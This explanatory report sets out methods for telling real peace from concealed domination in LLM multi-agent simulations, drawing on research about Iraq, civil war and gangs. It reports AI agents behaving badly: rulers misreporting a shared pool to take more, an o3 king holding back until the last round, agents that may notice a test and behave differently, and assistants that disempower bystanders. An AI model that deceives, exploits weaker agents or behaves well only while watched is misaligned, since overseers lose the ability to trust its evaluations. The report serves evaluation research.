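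| Average over four runs | Sighted agents | Blind agents |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16,345 | 7,323 |
| Share of actions that were attacks | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Killings per attack | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Killings per 1,000 agents per step | about 11 | about 17 |
| Killings per step in the whole world | about 180 | about 125 |

Sighted agents attacked a third as often, but their attacks were twice as likely to kill, so the risk to each agent was only about a third lower. In total they killed more, because there were more than twice as many of them, so the ranking depends on the denominator, as it does for the towns of *Emergence World*.

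A dying population can look violent. In the smallest worlds with attacks, three of the four blind populations used between 0.6% and 1.6% of their actions to attack. The fourth died out and averaged 56%, which Bejjani and colleagues attribute to its dwindling numbers. When few agents are left, each has a large effect on a per-agent average, and this one run raised the average across all four populations from about 1% to 15%. A total count of attacks would have given those last few agents very little weight.

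Bejjani and colleagues also varied the starting population in a world without attacks. Populations that began with 128 agents grew to an average peak of 3,178, and those that began with 8,192 peaked at 4,026. A small population can therefore grow in this world when no other population is present. The invasion criterion is harder to meet because it requires growth among established residents. Testing it would mean releasing a few agents from one lineage into a world that another lineage already fills.

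## How do conflict researchers tell a settlement from a completed conquest?

Conflict researchers have to work from records of who died, where and when, because they cannot move a few families into a conquered district to test whether the victors would leave them alone. Those records can look the same after a settlement as after one side has driven the other out.

The most closely argued case is Iraq in 2007. An insurgency began soon after the US-led invasion of 2003, and by 2006 militias from the country's two main Muslim communities, Sunni and Shia, were also killing each other's civilians, especially in Baghdad. According to *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012), monthly civilian deaths then fell from more than 1,700 in May 2007 to around 500 that December, and averaged around 200 from mid-2008 to mid-2011.

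### Rival explanations and their predictions

Many analysts credit the decline in violence to the "surge", in which the United States sent about 30,000 more soldiers and moved its troops from large fortified bases into small ones among the population. Others credit the Sunni "Awakening", in which most Sunni insurgents broke with their ally al-Qaeda in Iraq, stopped fighting the Americans, and joined local guard units called the Sons of Iraq for about $300 a month. Biddle and colleagues argue that the decline required both, because the former insurgents knew who and where the remaining fighters were, and American troops could protect the former insurgents from revenge.

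The remaining explanation is that sectarian cleansing reduced the killing by separating Sunnis and Shia. While the two communities shared the same streets, each had reason to fear the other and to drive it out. Once they lived apart, behind borders they could defend, there were fewer people within reach to attack and less reason to attack them. In the terms used for simulations, exposure fell, and the hazard may have fallen with it. The journalist Patrick Cockburn wrote that "the killing stopped because there was no one left to kill", which can't be literally true, since millions of Sunnis and Shia still lived in Iraq.

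| Explanation | Where violence should fall | When it should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Surge alone | Wherever the new troops and methods arrive | Quickly, even before local Sunni fighters change sides |
| Awakening alone | Wherever Sunni fighters change sides | Soon after they do, with or without extra American troops |
| Both together | Where Sunni fighters change sides under American protection | Slowly before they change sides, faster afterwards |
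| Cleansing | In mixed districts, as each comes under one group | Once the district's minority has gone |

The cleansing explanation can account for the whole country only if most of the violence took place in mixed districts or the violence elsewhere depended on the fighting in those districts.

### Looking for the people who left

Researchers cannot test the cleansing explanation by counting attacks unless they also measure who remained. Suppose a district starts with 1,000 minority households, and attackers hit one in a hundred of them each month. If a fifth of the remaining households flee every month, attacks fall from ten in the first month to fewer than one a month after a year. If every household stays but policing cuts the risk to each by a fifth every month, the monthly attack counts are the same, but 1,000 households remain after a year instead of 69.

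Agnew, Gillespie and colleagues (2008), in *Baghdad Nights*, used satellite images of city lights to estimate changes in population. Average brightness over Baghdad fell by 27% between March 2006 and December 2007, from 63 to 46 on the sensor's scale, while Mosul and Tikrit grew brighter. The biggest falls were in East and West Rashid, in the south-west of the city, at 44% and 36%. Both had been mixed areas with a Sunni majority. Agnew and colleagues concluded that cleansing probably explained the lower violence, because "locally, there is no one left to attack".

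The citywide dimming is statistically clear, but the argument depends on the local pattern, which is much less clear. Each of the ten security districts covers only four to eight cells of the image, and none of the ten changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Several districts also registered 180 when no cell in the city exceeded 181, so the sensor may have been unable to record any increase there.

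Electricity is another possible reason for the dimming. Baghdad had power for an average of 7.5 hours a day in late 2007, and each image shows only a single night. The satellite also took the last image at 11 pm and the earlier ones at 9 pm, although the later hour can't be the whole explanation if other cities brightened. Agnew and colleagues saw no sign that the power supply had changed much over the period.

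The timing also fits poorly with the cleansing explanation. By March 2007, when the surge was beginning, average brightness had dropped only from 63.5 to 61.6. Almost 90% of the dimming came in the following nine months, although militias had already emptied several mixed districts of Sunnis by the autumn of 2006. If the dimming was caused by people leaving, many of them left during the surge. It may instead have been caused by changes in the power supply, in which case it can't be used to test the cleansing explanation.

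Weidmann and Salehyan (2013), in *Violence and Ethnic Segregation*, approached the question with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules. The model used mapped data on violence and the ethnic make-up of Baghdad. In it, people attack members of the other group, and the victims' group then moves away. This simple process produced patterns consistent with the real ones, so cleansing could have generated what happened in Baghdad. But a model with more effective troops might fit as well, and Weidmann and Salehyan say they cannot fully resolve the dispute over the surge.

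In the model, even a small amount of policing greatly reduced later violence if it came early, but its effect fell quickly with delay. If the real city worked the same way, troops who arrived after most of the migration would have had much less violence left to prevent.

It is also uncertain how much separating groups reduces violence in cities. Bhavnani, Donnay and colleagues (2014) modeled Jerusalem in *Group segregation and urban violence* and found that separation can reduce violence, depending on the social distance between the groups. Balcells, Daniels and Escriba-Folch answer the title question of *Does Segregation Work to Prevent Ethnic Violence?* with "Not in Northern Ireland".

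### A test that went against cleansing

Biddle and colleagues worked mainly from a declassified US military log of 193,264 violent incidents between February 2004 and December 2008. They added data on civilian deaths from the monitoring group Iraq Body Count and interviewed 70 coalition officers who had served in Iraq between 2006 and 2008. The interviews covered 22 of the 25 districts where 90% of the 2006 incidents took place.

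The cleansing explanation does not fit where the violence occurred. Much of it in 2005 and 2006 was in Anbar, a province so uniformly Sunni that it had almost no mixed areas to separate. Violence also began to fall in Sunni areas eight months before it did in mixed ones. The timing does not fit either. Total incidents began to fall in May 2007, three months before sectarian killings did. If the end of sectarian killing had caused the other violence to fall, it should have come first.

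These findings count against cleansing as an explanation for the whole country, but it could still explain why Baghdad calmed. The deciding evidence there is whether the fighting stopped once one group controlled a district. By October 2006 the Mahdi Army, the largest Shia militia, had driven the Sunnis out of mixed districts in the north of the city such as Hurriyah, Shula and Washash. The fighting continued, with the militia using these districts as bases to attack the solidly Sunni areas next to them.

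Early in 2006, more than 1.5 million people lived in an unbroken Sunni area in Karkh and Mansour, in the centre of the city. By mid-2007 the Mahdi Army had taken perhaps half of it. When the killing declined, the other half still lay beside the front line and was full of possible targets. A shortage of targets therefore cannot explain the decline. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes entirely from interviews with coalition officers, who could see where the front line was but had less insight into why the militia advanced or stopped.

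The other explanations required different tests. If the Awakening alone had been enough, earlier attempts to change sides should have worked. But Sunni groups made at least four between 2004 and 2005, and all four collapsed. After the Anbar People's Council turned against al-Qaeda in late 2005, for example, a bomb killed 70 people at one of its police recruitment drives, and al-Qaeda killed almost half of the founding elders. The council disbanded within weeks.

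To separate the effect of the surge alone from that of the surge and Awakening together, Biddle and colleagues compared the trend in violence in 38 areas over the three months before and the three months after a Sons of Iraq unit formed there. Violence fell faster afterwards in 24 of the areas. On average, the monthly decline rose from 2.5% of an area's peak violence to 5.8%.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks. Of the 18 areas where units formed before August 2007, 14 fit the prediction. Only ten of the 20 areas where they formed in August or later fit, and the published averages imply that the decline in violence in those 20 did not speed up, perhaps partly because violence was already lower by then and had less far to fall. But the early units formed close to the national peak in violence, when almost any event would have come just before a steep decline. The comparison also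 includes no measure of cleansing, so it can't show whether the Sunni fighters changed sides because the Americans could protect them or because the Mahdi Army was beating them.

### Settling because one side is losing

In *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, a published exchange, three of the critics (Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues, 2013) think the test missed the most important decision. This was the ceasefire that Muqtada al-Sadr, the leader of the Mahdi Army, declared in late August 2007. In their view, he could stop fighting because he had already won the battle for Baghdad's neighbourhoods. They also object that the 38 areas include only one Baghdad neighbourhood east of the Tigris, leaving out Sadr City, the militia's stronghold, and Adhamiyah, where American troops had walled in one of the last Sunni enclaves.

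They find opinion surveys the most compelling evidence. The share of Iraqis who said that security in their neighbourhood had improved over the previous six months rose from 24% in August 2007, just before the ceasefire, to 46% in March 2008. Biddle and colleagues replied that each survey reflects everything that happened in its period, and the Sons of Iraq were also spreading in the months after the ceasefire.

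Hagan and colleagues also point out that civilian deaths almost halved between August and September. But according to Biddle and colleagues, the August figure includes more than 500 people killed in a single bombing of Yazidi communities in Sinjar, where the Mahdi Army had no fighters. Without that bombing, deaths fell by 591 from July to August, before the ceasefire could have had much effect, and by 462 from August to September, so the decline was steady and already under way.

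Lindsay and Long, in the same exchange, suggest that the cleansing and the Awakening reinforced each other. Sunnis in and around Baghdad were caught between the advancing Mahdi Army, al-Qaeda and the Americans. An alliance with the Americans protected them from the other two and stopped the Shia advance roughly where it stood, so the Awakening helped to secure the "success" of the cleansing. Biddle and colleagues partly agree, writing that the Sunnis were in real danger of losing Baghdad and that this probably influenced their decision to change sides at least as much as the surge did.

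In *Critique of "Testing The Surge"* (Musings on Iraq, 2012), Joel Wing adds that Iraqi deaths peaked in the last quarter of 2006, before the surge began. They fell from an average of 2,922 a month then to 2,480 in the second quarter of 2007, while attacks were increasing. Wing thinks the Shia victory was already reducing the death toll. But three quarters of the decline in the year after the peak came later, when the surge troops were in place and the Sons of Iraq were spreading. Wing also argues that the Mahdi Army was a loose collection of local groups, and that some may have been satisfied once they had taken the streets around them. In that case, the fact that Sunni districts remained elsewhere in the city would be weak evidence of whether a particular group still wanted to fight.

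Researchers could test the idea that killing in Baghdad dropped because attackers had run out of targets, and most of its predictions failed. The idea was reasonable, since the city had become far more segregated and one side was clearly winning. The explanation that the weaker side settled because it was losing has held up better, but the evidence for it is circumstantial because nobody systematically recorded what the Sunni fighters were thinking.

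Even if cleansing did not cause the decline in violence, Baghdad in 2008 was not at peace in the sense of presence, refusal and recovery. *Neighborhood Sectarian Displacement and the Battle for Baghdad* argues that the surge left the Mahdi Army's territorial gains in place at the expense of former Sunni residents, and that the resulting grievances contributed to later violence. It also reports that neighbourhoods where people were more afraid soon after the invasion had more displacement three years later, even after accounting for the violence in between. People may therefore leave before anyone attacks them, in which case a record of attacks would not explain their absence.

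### Why violence peaks just short of full control

The officers reported that Baghdad was relatively quiet behind the Mahdi Army's front line. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas offers a general explanation of such patterns in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). An armed group wants to punish civilians who help its enemy, but it needs local people to identify them, and people will inform only if the group can protect them from revenge.

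Where a group has full control, informing on people who help the enemy is safe, but hardly anyone helps the enemy. Where two groups are evenly matched, many people help the enemy, but few dare to inform on them. Killings peak where one group is dominant but its rival can still get in, because some people still help the rival and others feel safe enough to inform on them. The numbers below are invented for a village of 1,000 people.

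| The group's control | People helping its enemy | Chance that someone informs on each | Killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 90% | about 2 |
| Dominant but incomplete | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Evenly contested | 250 | 1% | 2 or 3 |

A group that conquers the village step by step therefore kills few people at first, then many, then few again. If killings fall from 30 to 2, the group may have completed its conquest, or it may have lost ground until neither side was in charge. Because the death count is nearly the same in both cases, a researcher needs to know who controls the village. The argument covers only selective killing, where the group picks out individuals. It doesn't cover shelling, which requires no informers and often happens where a group has little control.

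Kalyvas found broadly this pattern in villages of the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the fighting of 1943 and 1944. Computer simulations of the war in Afghanistan also support it. In one, based on data about where ethnic groups live, attacks on civilians were more frequent where one side had dominant but incomplete control than where control was complete or mixed. Its designers had adjusted the model to match the real locations of attacks, so the result shows that the mechanism can produce the observed pattern, but not that it did. Violence can also change who controls an area, so data on control and killings from a single point in time cannot show which caused the other.

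### São Paulo under one gang

Kalyvas wrote about civil wars, but criminologists have a similar dispute about São Paulo. The Brazilian state's homicide rate fell by about 70% between 1999 and 2010. Over roughly the same period, a prison gang, the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), came to dominate the state's prisons and the drug trade in many poor neighbourhoods.

The PCC could have reduced murders in two ways. It had no rivals left to fight for territory. It also restricted killing by others, partly because bodies attract police, and required people with a grievance to bring it to informal trials run by the gang. The absence of rivals reduces only killings between gangs, whereas the trials could also prevent murders over debts, insults and affairs.

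Ciro Biderman and colleagues compared neighbourhoods before and after the PCC took them over with neighbourhoods it had not yet taken over. They found that violent crime fell after a takeover, but the estimated effect accounts for only part of the citywide decline.

Critics point to other changes in the same years. Brazil tightened its gun laws in 2003, São Paulo reformed its police and imprisoned many more people, and the share of young men in the population shrank. Homicides had also started to fall before the gang's control was complete. An ageing population should lower homicides gradually almost everywhere, while a gang takeover should lower them one neighbourhood at a time. Testing this requires reliable takeover dates, which are hard to get because the PCC operates in secret. The PCC may also have chosen to expand first into places that were already changing.

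In May 2006, when the authorities moved gang leaders to a high-security prison, the PCC attacked police across the state. Hundreds of people died within days, many of them apparently killed by police officers in revenge. The homicide rate then resumed its decline. The attacks showed that the gang had kept its ability to kill during the quieter years, so at least some of the calm depended on its restraint. Calm that depends on a gang's restraint counts as domination under this report's definition, whatever share of the decline that restraint caused.

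### Repression that leaves little to count

Governments can also keep recorded violence low by acting before anyone resists. In *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016), the political scientists Emily Ritter and Courtenay Conrad distinguish repression that responds to protest from repression that prevents it. When prevention succeeds, the events that researchers usually count don't happen.

Suppose people in one country hold 100 protests in a year, and the police violently break up 30. A neighbouring government bans meetings, watches activists and detains organisers. Only four protests take place there, and the police violently break up three. The second government looks ten times gentler if we count violent dispersals, but it looks harsher if we divide by the number of protests, because its police broke up 75% of them, compared with 30% in the first country.

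The rate of repression per protest is not a fair comparison either, because the people who still protest are a selected group, like the states that challenge a determined defender in Fearon's account of deterrence. Ritter and Conrad argue that the observed relation between protest and repression can mislead because each side acts on what it expects the other to do.

Conflict researchers use rainfall to help estimate how governments respond to protest. Heavy rain keeps people at home regardless of the government's plans, so it changes the amount of protest without changing how repressive the government intended to be. This method does not measure prevention of protest. For that, researchers need records of detentions, bans, surveillance and censorship, many of which governments keep secret.

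### What researchers count besides deaths

Death tolls don't include families who flee after a threat, so researchers also track displacement. In surveys by the International Organization for Migration, 77% of the 8,623 displaced families interviewed in Anbar had come from Baghdad. Anbar was taking in people whom the fighting had driven from the capital, even though Biddle and colleagues were right that it had little mixed population of its own to separate. Whether such families later return is at least as informative as how many left. If killings have stopped and families can go home, keep their property and live there without paying for protection, that is good evidence of a settlement. If they stay away, researchers need to ask why, since some will have built a life elsewhere and others will still be afraid.

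Disappearances matter because an armed group can lower the homicide count by hiding bodies. Mexico's official register of missing people passed 100,000 in 2022, and those cases enter the murder statistics only if someone finds a body or establishes that the person was killed. A rise in disappearances while murders fall is a warning sign, but it is hard to interpret by itself because some of the missing are alive and families may have become more willing to report them.

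Territorial control is the hardest of these to measure. During the Vietnam War, American advisers graded thousands of hamlets every month on how firmly the South Vietnamese government controlled them, and Kalyvas later used those grades in his research. Researchers can use them to check whether a quiet hamlet was under firm control, contested, or in enemy hands. But the advisers were grading the progress of their own side's campaign, and a hamlet with no recorded attacks could easily look secure to them even if insurgents ran it at night. If the advisers inferred control from the absence of violence, researchers cannot use the grades to explain that absence.

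## Which checks separate peace from consolidation?

The advisers in Vietnam needed a measure of control that did not depend on counting attacks. Evaluators of AI agents can get one more easily, because a simulation logs every act and they can copy the simulated world and change it. Starting with the existing log and running new experiments only for questions it can't answer takes the least work. Reid and colleagues advise combining several kinds of evidence when assessing groups of agents, which makes sense here too because every check gives the wrong result in some situations.

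One invented world can illustrate all the checks. Ten agents, A to J, live for 60 days beside a fertile field with a single gate. Each eats one unit of food a day, but an agent outside the field can gather only 0.4 units a day. The harm metric is attacks per day, which averages 3.6 over the first ten days and zero over the last ten.

### Checks on the existing log

The first check is the survival curve, because every other number depends on which agents are still alive. In this world the curve falls from ten agents to seven between days 11 and 20, when G, H and I starve, and then stays flat. The metric does not count these deaths because starvation is not an attack.

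The next check is harm per pair at risk. The first ten days had 90 ordered pairs of agents, or 900 pair-days, and 36 attacks, a rate of 0.04 attacks per pair-day. In the last ten days, J was outside the gate and only six agents could reach one another, which left 30 ordered pairs, or 300 pair-days. At the earlier rate they would have made 12 attacks, but they made none.

Splitting the attacks by perpetrator changes that estimate. A made 27 of the 36 early attacks, a rate of 0.30 per pair-day, against 0.011 for everyone else. Since A is still alive, we would expect about 18 attacks in the last ten days, 15 by A on its five remaining neighbours and about three by the others. The missing agents therefore explain half the fall, from 36 attacks to 18, and something else explains the rest. One clue is that 22 of A's 27 attacks were on the three agents that later starved.

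In the games with kings, Borah similarly counted how often rulers and subordinates each took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount. Averaged across models, kings who could misreport the pool took more than that share about 3.5 times as often as their subordinates, a difference that a group total would not show.

Evaluators should then follow the worst-off agent over time. J gathered 3.2 units a day until day 45, when A shut it out of the field. Its store has since fallen from 18 units to 9 and will run out around day 75. A snapshot on day 60 would show only that J is alive and has food.

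The log also contains gifts. B, C, D, E and F each give A two units of food a day. Over the last ten days they gave A 100 units, and A gave nothing back.

### Concentration and the effective number of agents

The last check on the log is how few agents hold what matters. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

*Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of a decentralised AI network, gives the minimum of the concentration index H as 1/n, when n agents hold equal shares. The maximum is 1, when one agent holds everything. The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of agents, or the number of equal holders that would produce the same concentration. If one agent holds 91% and nine hold 1% each, H is 0.83 and the effective number is about 1.2, although ten agents are alive.

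On day 60 of the invented world, A holds 391 of the 500 units of stored food, its five neighbours hold 20 each, and J holds nine. The effective number is 1.6.

Dead agents add nothing to a sum of squares, so a lone survivor has an effective number of 1. The Gini coefficient misleadingly rates the same outcome as perfectly equal. However, the effective number would also fall from ten to five if half the agents moved away and the rest shared everything equally, so evaluators should report it next to the survival curve. In *Emergence World*, Akkil and colleagues already calculate a sum of squared shares for the types of relationship that agents declare, such as rival or best friend. Applying the same calculation to the agents' credits would take very little extra work.

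Whether an evaluation shows peace or consolidation depends on which quantity the evaluator measures. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.58 for scores after taxes, refunds and bonuses, and 0.75 for raw node counts, which track activity more directly. The 95% intervals overlap (0.41 to 0.72 and 0.57 to 0.84), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

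In the invented world, control of the gate matters more than stored food. Only A can open it, so the effective number of agents controlling the field is 1. Control can also be indirect, as it would be if B held the gate and A controlled B. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes an index that traces such chains of control through company shareholdings. It also notes that concentration indices do not show how control is divided within the leading group or what role intermediaries play.

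All this makes peace look unlikely but does not rule it out. The gifts might be fair payment for a field that A planted and guards, and J might have lost access for stealing.

### Measuring what agents are able to do

A log records what agents did, while domination depends on what they could do. Several published measures try to put a number on that.

The best-known measure is empowerment, the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into the future state of the world. In a deterministic world, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about, so eight outcomes give three bits. Empowerment is easy to apply because it requires no knowledge of the agent's goals, but for the same reason it counts useless options in full. If J is starving but can choose among 16 patches of barren scrub, it still has four bits of empowerment.

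*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this error can be arbitrarily large. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. An assistant that blocks every goal but leaves the person seven switches to flip gives them nine bits of empowerment, while one that puts every goal within reach gives them only 3.7.

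Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. For each goal an individual might have, they take the probability C that the individual would attain it by trying, discounted for delay. Individual power is then

I = log₂(sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

They require ζ to be greater than 1 and suggest 2, so that reliable options count for more than doubtful ones. Someone certain to attain any of four goals has two bits of power. To combine individuals, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives the weakest the most weight. With its inequality parameter set to 1, group power is

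P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−I) over all individuals)

If four agents can each attain four goals, P is 0. If one agent can attain 13 goals and the others can attain one each, the average is still four, but P falls to −1.6. A dominant agent's extra options therefore do little to offset the other agents' lack of options.

The formula is meant for humans living alongside an AI system, so using it for weak agents alongside a strong one is an adaptation. The formula also requires C for goals that nobody is pursuing. For weeks, B has not tried to keep its whole harvest, so the log cannot show what would happen if it did.

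Making one agent more powerful can weaken another. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, notes that in some shared worlds an agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it, while in others all agents can gain. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured such losses in small, generated grid worlds where an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander pursues its own goals. The study compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant and under one that acted at random.

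The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 96% when the assistant was trained to infer the user's goal and act on it, and 27% when it was trained to maximise the user's empowerment. Several other conditions had rates near 50%, which are harder to interpret because the definition counts any loss above zero, and sampling error alone could produce small losses in many layouts.

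Some of the damage would not appear in an attack count. One assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box, because moving the box would not have helped the user. Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. This objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 affected layouts, but the user earned significantly less reward.

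Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a check that evaluators can calculate from logs. It compares how often agents attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would satisfy one picked at random from their possible goals. Suppose B pursues one of four assigned goals each day. If it succeeds on 90% of days, while a random goal comes true on 25%, B's efforts affect what happens to it. If both figures are 25%, its efforts make no difference. The formula expresses the gap in bits, and the first case scores 1.4 out of a possible 2. The score is also positive when B succeeds on 0% of days, as it might if A always blocked whatever B wanted, so evaluators should report which figure is higher.

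Empowerment and a measure of how clearly outcomes reveal an agent's goal are related, but an evaluator could easily reach a different conclusion by switching from one to the other. In 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, they picked the same best state 57.8% of the time, compared with the 2% expected by chance.

### Copying the world

To find out what would happen if B refused, an evaluator can copy the complete state of the world at the end of day 60, including the agents' memories, and run many copies forward. She changes one thing in some of these copies, called branches, and leaves the others unchanged as controls.

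Software for this exists. *WhatIf* (2026) saves the agents' prompt histories and internal counters after each round of a simulation, and can resume from a chosen round. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replays the recorded actions up to the fork and calls the language model only after it. Its branches can change the environment but not the population, so removing or reintroducing an agent would require extending the software. Its agents also remember only their last eight actions by default, which may be too few to include the defeat that taught an agent to obey.

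Zhang and colleagues overstate what a single pair of branches can show when they attribute a difference between two branches to the intervention alone. A language model can respond differently to the same situation on a second try. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) makes the weaker claim that a fork allows a controlled comparison but does not prove causation by itself. Researchers still have to state their assumptions, their number of repeats and any confounders.

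Too little randomness is also a problem. Borah and Piatti and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable next piece of text. Thirty branches run this way could be nearly identical. A higher temperature or a random order of turns would make them more informative.

### How many branches are enough

If the true chance of an attack in a branch is p, then n independent branches all stay free of attacks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no attacks:

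p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n except when n is small.

| Branches, none with an attack | Highest attack rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Zero attacks in 30 branches is therefore compatible with a true attack rate near 10%. Borah used five runs for each condition, and zero attacks in five runs would be compatible with a rate of almost 50%.

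Comparing changed branches with controls takes more branches. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, you need about 32 branches of each kind to tell a 10% rate from a 40% rate, and about 82 of each to tell 20% from 40%.

Running more branches of one world also does not make up for studying only one world. If a model produces a dominant agent in one run out of five, an evaluator who picks a single run and copies it 300 times has an 80% chance of picking one without a dominant agent.

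### Four tests

The branch counts below are for an evaluator who wants to rule out attack rates above roughly 10% or detect large differences from the controls.

| Test | Peace predicts | Consolidation predicts | What to log | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reintroduction: bring back a lost or weakened agent | Others leave it alone or help, and it builds up a store | Others attack it, bar its way or make it pay | Who acts first; the agent's access and daily food | 30, plus 30 controls |
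| Removal: take out the dominant agent | The rest live much as before, or miss its help | Payments stop and the worst-off agent recovers | Everyone's food; attacks; who takes over | 32, plus 32 controls |
| Refusal: a weak agent declines a demand or tries to leave | It loses at most the benefits of the deal | It suffers attack, lockout or some other loss | Every agent's response; the refuser's later income | 30, plus 30 controls |
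| Restored resources: give a weak agent back what it lost | It keeps, uses or freely trades them | They pass to the dominant agent | Where each unit ends up, and by what route | 30, plus 30 controls |

The **reintroduction** check is based on the invasion criterion from ecology. In the invented world, the evaluator restores G with nine units of food and no memory of its earlier defeats. Over the next 20 days, A attacks G in 24 of 30 branches, and in the other six G starts giving A tribute. None of the control branches contains an attack, so A had stayed peaceful only because nobody was challenging its position.

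A newcomer can also upset a real peace. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to four established agents, the equality score fell from 94.4 to 71.7. The number of runs in which the resource lasted also fell, from eight out of 15 to five, but that difference could easily be chance. In one run the newcomer caught a lot at first, then cut back after the others talked to it, so a peaceful group may be disrupted and then recover. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) found that persistently extreme agents can shift a group's behaviour, and that the size of the shift depends on the model, the setting and the share of extremists.

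The returning agent should have the same instructions as the others, and the log should show which agent attacked first. Running the test with G's memories intact is also useful, because an agent that remembers losing its food may return to retaliate.

*Emergence World* nearly included a natural version of this test. The mixed town approved a proposal for a new agent called Lux, and two of the survivors published a letter welcoming it, but Lux never appeared.

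**Removal** clearly affects food in the invented world. Without A, the payments stop in every branch, and J returns to the field in 29 of 32. But in nine branches the others fight over the gate, while no attacks occur in the controls. An evaluator who looked only at attacks would conclude that A had been keeping the peace. To some extent it had, but J died as a result and the neighbours lost most of their surplus.

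Removing a useful coordinator also harms the remaining agents. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a shared resource for up to six cycles. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful lasted 4.5 cycles on average with elected leaders and 1.9 without leaders. But groups under a permanent leader with competitive instructions lasted only 1.1 cycles, less than the groups without leaders.

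These groups either started with a leader or started without one, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a group loses its leader midway. Leaders also received instructions about how much to value other agents' rewards, but ordinary agents did not, so some of the benefit may come from adding considerate agents rather than from leadership.

A third set of branches can separate the effects of A's coordination from those of its control over the gate. The evaluator leaves A in place but lets every agent open the gate. If the other agents do better than in the controls and fight less than when A is gone, A's coordination helped them but its control over the gate harmed them.

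The **refusal** check comes closest to testing for domination in Pettit's sense. The evaluator forces B to keep its harvest, regardless of what B would have chosen. A then shuts B out or attacks it in 27 of 30 branches. After a lockout, B earns 0.4 units a day, compared with 3.2 when A is absent.

That comparison matters because an agent can also lose something by refusing a fair arrangement. If A supplied tools in return for food, it could reasonably stop if B no longer provided the food. B would then lose the tools, but it should not end up worse off than if A had never existed.

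The **restored resources** test checks whether a weak agent can recover. The evaluator gives C, one of the agents that pay A, an extra 50 units of food. After 20 days, A typically holds 38 of them. If C had eaten more or worked less instead, the extra food would not have reached A, and C's poverty might have had another cause. This is the easiest of the four tests to add to a system like *SocioVerse2*, because it changes only a quantity in the environment.

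### Reading the results together

The next table sets out what each explanation of a low count should look like in the log and in the branches.

| Explanation | In the log | In the branches |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | All agents alive and within reach; worst-off agent stable | Others tolerate a newcomer; refusing costs only the deal; restored resources stay |
| Incapacity to harm | Failed attacks, or few actions of any kind | Attacks begin once agents have the energy or tools |
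| No targets left | Deaths come before the quiet; few pair-days remain | Survivors attack a reintroduced agent |
| Submission | Weak agents alive; one-way gifts; few refusals | Refusal brings punishment; payments stop when the dominant agent is gone |
| Exclusion | An agent with few contacts and a falling income | It recovers when the dominant agent is gone, and meets force if it tries to return before then |
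| Uncounted channel | Deaths or losses that no counted act explains | Refusal leads to the same losses, without a counted attack |

The invented world matches several rows. G, H and I are no longer there to attack, J is excluded, and the five neighbours submit. The lockouts and forced payments are also uncounted harm. Restraint fits badly because A attacks or punishes almost every agent that does not give way.

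Results will often be ambiguous. If agents attack newcomers but accept refusals from one another, they may be hostile to strangers without any agent dominating the group. If an agent tolerates small refusals but punishes large ones, the evaluator has to judge whether the large ones broke a fair agreement.

### What can still go wrong

A dominant agent that holds back will pass most of these checks. In a surviving run of Borah's games with OpenAI's o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, much like the GPT-4o king. Before that round, the survival curve, the harm count and the worst-off agent's income could all look good. Measuring the concentration of control would still reveal the king's position, because the king alone could take everything.

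Borah's agents know how many rounds remain, so an evaluator could test what the king's restraint depends on with another branch, copying the game at round six and telling the king that this round is the last. If the king then takes everything, its earlier restraint depended on expecting to rule for longer. If it doesn't, that is better evidence of restraint than six more quiet rounds, though Pettit would still call the peasants dominated.

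Agents may also recognise a test. A dead neighbour that reappears without explanation strongly hints at one, and GPT-4o attacked far less often when Masumori and Ikegami presented a life-or-death scenario as a game. A ruler that suspects a test might leave one refusal unpunished. Evaluators can make the changes less conspicuous by including returns, departures and windfalls in the world's rules from the first day. They can also search the agents' written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none would not prove that the agents suspected nothing.

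Researchers have tried parts of this procedure on AI agents. They have measured survival, inequality and responsibility for overuse, and they have added newcomers, compared groups with and without leaders, and forked simulations. None of the agent studies discussed so far used a fork to bring back a dead agent or remove a dominant one, and none ran the refusal or restored-resources test as described here. These tests come from ecology and political thought, and their error rates are unknown.

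Evaluators could estimate the checks' error rates by running them on worlds where the answer is already known. They might build 20 worlds in which a scripted agent extorts its neighbours and 20 in which scripted agents trade fairly, then ask people who have not seen the scripts to classify each world from the results. Some of the fair worlds should include a rich but harmless agent, since the checks seem most likely to misjudge that case.

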